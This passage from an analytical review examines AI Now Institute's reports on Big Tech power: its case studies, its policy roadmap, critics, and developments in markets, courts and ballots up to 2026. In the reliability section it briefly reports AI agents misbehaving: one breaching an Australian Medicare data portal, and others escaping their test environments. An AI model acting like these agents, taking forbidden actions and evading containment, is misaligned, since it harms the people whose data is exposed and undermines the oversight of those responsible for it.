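MyCity is New York City's online portal for city services. The city worked with Microsoft to add a chatbot, which told one resident that an employer could legally fire someone for filing a sexual harassment complaint. When the city asked what data the chatbot had learned from, Microsoft said that the information was proprietary. A city official then told a council hearing that the vendor should judge whether the tool was effective. By 2025, the city had spent more than $100 million on private contracts for the whole portal, not just the chatbot. These facts make a strong case against the way the city bought and supervised the software, but they are weaker support for Artificial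 Power's suggestion that the real aim may have been to centralise data and outsource public work. The AI Now Institute had itself joined a coalition that testified against MyCity in 2024.

The other prominent case is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at the start of Trump's second term. Its officials said AI could find savings, detect fraud and identify which jobs were "mission critical". After DOGE cut the Social Security Administration's staff by 12 percent, there were reports of website crashes and phone waits of more than four hours. DOGE employees also gained access to tax, credit and benefit records. The head of Workday, a business software company, called DOGE a "tremendous opportunity" to sell the company's products to the government.

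Brennan and colleagues write that whether DOGE was really using AI is "beside the point", because talk of AI was enough to justify the cuts. This is a reasonable claim about political rhetoric, but it means the four-hour waits are evidence of what happens when an agency loses staff, and provide little evidence about the software.

An older case from Michigan includes an error rate, so readers can judge the whole system and not only its worst mistake. The state spent $47 million on an automated system to detect benefit fraud and accused more than 60,000 residents, but 70 percent of the system's determinations were wrong.

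Cases like these can show that a harm occurs, how it comes about and which safeguard was missing, but not how common it is, because the authors looked for failures and did not count the systems that worked. They argue that many failures remain hidden, since the public learned of these only after the victims went to court. That is true, but systems that work without incident don't make the news either. To test whether "consistently" is accurate, a researcher would need to choose the systems before knowing the results, for example by following every one that a state bought in a particular year. The authors allow some exceptions, calling it "indisputable" that AI could help cancer research, though they credit older techniques and not chatbots.

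### The roadmap

In the last chapter, *A Roadmap for Action*, the authors call AI "a fight about power, not progress" and set out a plan of action. They first advise campaigners to concentrate on issues that affect people's daily lives and budgets, and suggest two besides opposition to DOGE. Local groups can fight data centres over electricity bills, water and pollution, and one in Indiana has already called for a moratorium on the largest. Campaigners can also seek bans on using surveillance data to set individual prices and wages. Legislators had introduced bills on these practices in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois.

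Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at the institute, wrote the part on labour organising, in which she describes several successes. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023 and won contract terms on generative AI. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of software that underestimated how sick patients were, and nurses at University of Southern California hospitals got a promise that AI would not replace them. In Pennsylvania, a public sector union negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI.

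Dehlendorf thinks unions can go further and change the direction of the technology industry. She wants them to make plans for each sector, defend public services, campaign against individual companies such as Amazon, promote state and local laws, and organise everyone from software engineers to the African workers who label training data. But nearly all her successes are against employers that use AI rather than companies that build it. She acknowledges that union membership in the technology sector is negligible and that nobody has seriously tried to organise it on a large scale, so changing the industry's direction is still mostly a hope.

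The third part is the "zero trust" agenda. In computer security the phrase describes a network that keeps checking its users instead of trusting anyone who has got inside. Brennan and colleagues apply it to AI companies, using principles that the institute had published with two other advocacy groups in 2023: enforce existing laws at once, adopt bright-line rules, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems work and are not harmful. Their sample rules would ban:

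- software that claims to detect emotions;
- social scoring, which means ranking people by their behaviour or predicted traits;
- the use of surveillance data to set prices or wages;
- the use of AI to deny health insurance claims;
- the sale of surveillance data about workers;
- the replacement of public school teachers with AI;
- sexually explicit deepfakes, and deepfakes about elections.

Some of these lines are less clear than others. An insurer could have software recommend a denial and an employee approve it with a click. Kak and Myers West had already warned in 2023 that people defer to such recommendations. A school could keep its teachers but give most of their work to a program.

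*Artificial Power* also proposes that makers of general-purpose AI models publish details of their training data and submit to independent testing. If a company trained a model on illegally obtained data, regulators could make the company delete both the model and the data, a remedy the FTC has already used. Power grids, nuclear plants and armed forces could not use these models until the models passed conventional safety engineering tests. Data centres would have to report their energy and water use every quarter, sign long contracts that cover the cost of new power lines, and add new renewable energy to the same grid.

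The most drastic proposals are structural. Brennan and colleagues would bar cloud providers from the market for general-purpose models, make Big Tech firms sell their cloud businesses, and forbid chip designers to invest in AI developers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have paid for much of the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the roadmap includes no other source for sums that large. The lack of a replacement may not trouble Brennan and colleagues, who want less development on that scale.

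The fourth part is about alliances. If employers record how people work and then use the recordings to train software that replaces them, a privacy rule can also protect jobs. Companies usually cite national security as a reason not to regulate, but it can also be a reason to regulate. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers in hospitals, airports and courts, which showed the danger of relying on so few suppliers. Artificial Power also recommends exploiting disputes within the industry, such as Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

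Finally, Brennan and colleagues call for public investment in innovation that does not centre on AI. They cite the National AI Research Resource as an example of how public investment can go wrong. It grew out of a 2021 federal report that raised concerns about consolidation in the industry, but its 2024 pilot relied partly on donations, including $24 million in computing from Nvidia. More than three hundred researchers gained access to data or computing power, but the industry stayed as concentrated as before. Brennan and colleagues would require publicly funded projects to avoid military work and dependence on private companies, and to support climate goals and unionised workers. They also want governments to employ people with enough expertise to recognise when AI is the wrong tool. They criticise other proposals for public AI as short on detail, but their own proposal is the vaguest part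 of the roadmap.

### What changed after 2023

*Artificial Power* keeps most of the principles of *Confronting Tech Power*. Brennan and colleagues still want bright-line rules, data minimization, closer scrutiny of mergers that combine data, and legal duties for developers of general-purpose models. They still distrust audits as a main policy, though they now ask for compulsory testing by independent third parties. Their structural remedies are more specific, targeting cloud providers, chip designers and model developers instead of online platforms in general.

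Other demands are less prominent or missing. The antitrust bills that Kak and Myers West urged Congress to pass appear only as an example of reforms that the industry fought by invoking China. The roadmap does not mention trade agreements or shareholder proposals, and the sample prohibitions do not include a general ban on facial recognition, the leading success story of 2023. Data centres, previously covered in a short chapter on climate, are now central to the argument.

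The 2023 report was chiefly for regulators and policy advocates, whereas *Artificial Power* offers strategies for "community organizers, policymakers, and the public". Kak explained the change to WIRED, in remarks that appear in the AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy*. She said that the institute had been "quite focused" on government policy, but that such efforts would fail "unless power is built from below". By then, the Trump administration had dismissed Democratic commissioners at the FTC, where she and Myers West had once worked.

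The list of contributors grew from eighteen outside readers to 51 people, four of them from AI Now itself. It includes academics, such as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, and many campaigners. Some come from groups that the roadmap presents as models, including National Nurses United and the Indiana group that wants a data centre moratorium. These contributors gave the authors first-hand knowledge of the campaigns, but not a detached opinion of how well they had worked.

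The two reports differ most sharply on large-scale AI. In 2023 Kak and Myers West objected to the firms that controlled it and proposed rules for its developers. Two years later, they and Brennan write that campaigners cannot defeat "tech oligarchy" without "rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". They do not reject every use of AI, and they warn that smaller models will not help if the same companies sell them alongside the large ones. Yet many of their detailed demands, such as making models work on any company's cloud, assume that large models will continue to exist.

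## Reception, and how the claims have fared to December 2026

Journalists mostly summarized the two reports' arguments and asked the authors to explain them. Detailed reviews are scarce. The economists and trade associations that reject the argument about concentration have usually been responding to officials such as Lina Khan, so most of the debate about AI Now's central claim does not mention AI Now.

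### Press, scholars and officials

Fox News published one of the fuller news accounts of *Confronting Tech Power* within about a week of its release, under the headline *AI concentrating more power in Big Tech's hands, NYU researchers warn*. The institute had left NYU in 2022, so the headline was out of date, but the story summarised the report fairly, including its proposals on data minimization and antitrust. For an opposing view, Fox quoted Peter St. Onge, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who said that the most important question was whether Silicon Valley or its Chinese equivalent would get there first, and that regulation tends to kill jobs. He was talking about AI in general, not the report, but his remarks illustrate the belief that Kak and Myers West say gives Big Tech its geopolitical advantage.

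Other coverage was friendlier. Myers West told MIT Technology Review that the start of a new hype cycle gave lawmakers a "unique opportunity", according to an extract in the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI risks concentrating Big Tech's power. Here's how to stop it*. Business Insider covered the report in April 2023 and returned to it in December, using the three advantages to explain why Big Tech would come out ahead in generative AI, according to the institute's press pages. Brian Merchant, then a Los Angeles Times columnist, cited the report in support of Hollywood's striking writers in *Your boss wants AI to replace you*. By 2026 he was the institute's journalist in residence, according to its *Press* page.

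*Artificial Power* had a similar reception. DigiconAsia's *The AI gold rush fuels inequality and risks democracy, new report warns* (2025) summarised it without any outside opinion. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, host Alix Dunn told Kak and Myers West that they were right about "basically everything". When Dunn asked whether they had got anything wrong, Myers West replied that she would love to be wrong, but named no mistake. Kak said that the reports had become "much more opinionated" and that the authors were openly trying to steer their field.

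Kak also traced the chapter of case studies to 2024, when AI Now and other groups expected Senator Chuck Schumer's roadmap on AI to put off regulation and prepared a reply in advance. They were tired of hearing that AI was too new to regulate when they had a decade of evidence about automated systems. In the chapter they tried to show that enough was already known to act, which takes fewer cases than showing how often AI fails.

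Scholars have mainly cited the institute for its framing. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) quotes the 2023 report on the tech industry's power, alongside a World Economic Forum ranking that lists "technological power concentration" as a leading global risk. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of US Senate hearings, uses a later article in which Kak, Myers West and Whittaker made the same case, but neither paper tests the claim.

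Among government officials, Alvaro Bedoya, then an FTC commissioner, echoed the report most clearly. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AI Supply Chain*, he said at a November 2023 event hosted by AI Now and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, that large technology companies owned or controlled most of what is needed to dominate AI, from chips to the user interface. But Kak and Myers West had recently worked at the FTC, whose chair already held similar views, so his speech is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind.

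### The opposing case

The main objection is that the AI industry is too competitive to be called a monopoly. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank that generally favours the technology industry, saw no evidence of significant barriers to entering the generative AI market and called worries about data "speculative and unsubstantiated". It pointed to OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral as new companies competing with the largest technology companies. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, says competition is intense at every level, from chips to applications.

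The libertarian Cato Institute argues that it is too early to know which AI companies will win. It says an observer in 2000 might have thought that eBay, Yahoo! and MySpace had secured control of the internet (though MySpace did not yet exist), and a regulator who acted on that belief would have targeted the wrong companies. Cato also notes that venture capitalists put $4.7 billion into AI start-ups in February 2024 alone, which it thinks they would not have done if the winners were already known. But Kak and Myers West had already written in 2023 that start-ups usually compete to be bought by a large firm. Investors can profit from such a sale without the market becoming any less concentrated.

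Some independent analysts have disagreed with the industry. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that commercial AI "seems poised to become less competitive over time" because incumbents control computing infrastructure, data, models and distribution, a list close to AI Now's own.

Critics have also attacked the proposal that companies should prove a product safe before release. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson wrote an essay on the problems with an "FDA for algorithms" (the US Food and Drug Administration). AI Now, which studied the agency at length in 2024, lists their essay alongside a paper in favour of licensing in *Why an independent agency, and why the FDA*.

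AI Now disagrees with many AI safety researchers about which dangers deserve attention. In WIRED in November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, distinguished real safety concerns from what she considers unsubstantiated claims about human extinction, and recommended established risk assessment methods.

### Concentration

A few months after the 2023 report, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) reached a related conclusion by analysing costs in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They argue that training a leading model is very expensive but each additional use costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of users grows, which favours whoever is already biggest. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where a single supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several could, but they expected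 intense competition among less capable models. They also found that large technology companies had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and three other AI firms. Myers West commented on their draft.

Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described "fierce competition" among leading developers, in "stark contrast" to 2023, when GPT-4 had been well ahead. Sixteen laboratories had since passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users choose the better of two answers. OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale, which means users would prefer its answer only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this to show how open the market was to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few people could spend that much.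 They still thought that economies of scale could concentrate the market later.

Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argued more strongly that the AI market is competitive in the New York Times in February 2026. According to an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026), users switch so easily that companies have to pass their gains on to them. A $20 monthly subscription still cost $20 after three years, although it bought far more. The price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Falling prices suggest that no developer has a monopoly, but they are little help in judging the political power that worries AI Now.

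Chinese companies have added to the pressure by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Fortune's *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI* (2025), Jinhui Yuan, a co-founder of the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow, said that such models were much cheaper to use for a given task. He also said that most of his customers got better results from open models than from proprietary ones after training the open models further on their own data. Yuan sells hosting for these models, so he has a commercial interest in promoting them. Open models also only partly answer AI Now's argument, because many users will still rent the computers to run them on, as Yuan's customers do.

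Competition authorities have found the least competition in cloud services. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished its two-year *Cloud services market investigation* by recommending that its board consider special rules for Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance* reported that the regulator thought AI had only a limited influence on cloud competition so far but would matter more. In March 2026 the board decided not to open cloud investigations for now, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) calls a surprise. The board accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on moving data and connecting services, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* (2026).

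The European Commission went further on 25 June 2026, when it issued a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should fall under the Digital Markets Act (PYMNTS, *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation*, 2026). This EU law places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on. Neither cloud service met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, but the Commission found that they were the two largest in the EU (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission planned to make the finding final in November, according to Dobler (*EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure im November zu Gatekeepern erklären*, 2026).

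AI Now's claim has therefore held up better for computing power than for models. In March 2024 Kak told the Financial Times that the winner would be whoever had the best infrastructure and access to consumers, not the best model, and she applied the 2023 report's word "barnacles" to the start-ups Inflection and Mistral. The word suited Inflection, since Microsoft had just hired most of its staff. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since become very large companies because of their models, so "barnacle" no longer describes either well, though both may still depend on the cloud providers.

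### Profits

Anthropic's accounts contradict the statement in *Artificial Power* that no profitable uses of AI were even on the horizon. The company made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about a year after Brennan and colleagues published the report. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.

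The same accounts do not settle the argument about a bubble. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs to keep growing quickly. Its quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which fits AI Now's argument that the owners of computing power are paid whether or not the developers make a profit.

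Other sceptics have also overstated their case. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares generative AI to Uber and says that neither ever sold a product that enough people would buy at a profitable price. But Uber had reported an annual operating profit for 2023, and Anthropic had its first profitable quarter soon after the article appeared. In Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits From Bloomberg's Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A*, Furman draws a more useful distinction between a bubble in valuations, which worries him more, and one in the technology. AI can be useful and profitable while investors overpay for the companies that make it.

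AI Now has put more weight on public money since 2025. In a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article, listed by the institute, it argued that the federal government was already bailing out the AI industry through regulatory changes and public funds that would protect companies if private investors withdrew. The argument doesn't depend on AI being unprofitable, but it would be stronger with an estimate of how much the companies would have spent without the help.

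### Reliability

In the executive summary of *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues say their objections hold whether or not AI works well on its own terms, and add that "it often doesn't". On Computer Says Maybe, Myers West gave the example of language models that make things up, which companies still want to use to advise doctors and prepare nuclear licensing documents. She also said there was too little evidence that AI makes anyone more productive.

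The technology has improved enormously since then. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put this at up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, most of them in software. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

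AI has also solved well-known open problems in mathematics. An analysis on the website LessWrong, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. AI in general can no longer accurately be described as a technology that fails at basic tasks.

These results don't settle whether a government office should rely on AI. METR's main measure allows a model to fail half the time, which would be disastrous in a system that decides benefit claims. Software tasks and proofs are also easier to check than welfare decisions, because a program can often do it. The New York chatbot that gave employers illegal advice had no such check. A better model would have made fewer mistakes, but the city would still have had no better way to find the remaining ones.

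In 2026 the more serious failures involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The incidents are better evidence for AI Now's demand that companies prove their systems safe before release than for the view that AI doesn't work, because an agent has to be quite capable to do this. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the institute, told the New York Times that the companies were responsible because they had failed to take standard security precautions.

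AI Now has sometimes been too quick to suspect hype. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, Khlaaf said the company had left out details needed to verify its claims, and The Guardian later quoted her calling the announcement "a marketing post". She was right about the missing details, but an outside review of the public evidence, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws. The review found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

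### Bills, courts and the EU AI Act

Congress did not pass the antitrust package that Kak and Myers West supported. Senators reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in June 2023, and it lapsed again when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Open App Markets Act was reintroduced in June 2025.

Courts have ruled for AI Now's side in some cases but have not ordered the structural remedies it wanted. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. A year later he refused to make it sell the Chrome browser, but banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data. He gave weight to the new competition from generative AI. AI Now objected that he had failed to examine the wider AI market, where Google is also powerful, and called the reasoning a "dangerous precedent".

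In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for advertising technology. Kak and Myers West had used the complaint in this case for their account of DoubleClick, and the court accepted a large part of what it alleged. The FTC wanted Meta to give up Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg found that the agency had not proved a current monopoly, largely because Meta now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The market had changed by the time the case was decided, which supports the 2023 report's advice to stop harmful mergers in advance.

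The EU AI Act is the law that most closely matches a recommendation. Kak and Myers West had opposed exempting the developers of general-purpose models, and the final Act gives those developers specific duties, including documentation. The duties took effect in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped their test environments. Many groups lobbied for such duties, so the match does not show that AI Now's report was decisive.

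*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the EU, argues that Europe already has much of the law it needs in its privacy, competition, labour and environmental rules, but still has to connect them. Kak and Myers West gave campaigners similar advice in 2023.

### From the roadmap to the ballot

AI Now's first large campaign after *Artificial Power* was a defensive one, against a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that Congress was considering. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill. Kak saw a broader coalition forming, but admitted in AI Now's *Why the AI moratorium's defeat may signal a new political era* that people find it easier to agree on what they don't want. Later that month AI Now joined dozens of labour, consumer and environmental groups in backing a People's AI Action Plan,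 a reply to the Trump administration's similarly named plan.

The institute then developed the roadmap's advice on data centres. Its *Research* page lists a November 2025 study on the weakening of nuclear regulation for the sake of AI, and the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* of 1 April 2026. The roadmap's proposals included making data centres report their energy use and pay for their own power lines. The toolkit has a more ambitious goal, according to its subtitle, of using state and local measures "to Stop Rampant AI Data Center Expansion". The institute also continued its work on labour with a second report on apps that hire nurses by the shift.

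On 19 October 2026 AI Now and the media organisation More Perfect Union held the People's AI Assembly in New York. The speakers included Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Lina Khan and the writers Arundhati Roy and Naomi Klein. In his speech, Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres, according to Gizmodo. The assembly linked AI to wider economic grievances, as the roadmap had urged campaigners to do. It had a well-known mayor on stage, but several of the participants were already allies of the institute.

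Two weeks later, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, November 2026). Opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, as local groups had before *Artificial Power* appeared. Brennan and colleagues had pointed to one of those groups as a model.

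AI Now almost immediately cited the results in opposing a bill in Congress. Its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), issued on 13 November, called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the industry. It also objected that the bill would override the few powers that state, local and tribal authorities have over Big Tech, and would speed up data centre construction in return for "token ratepayer protections". According to the statement, voters had just rejected "the AI buildout". However, the ballot measures were about local construction, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could have voted against a nearby data centre.
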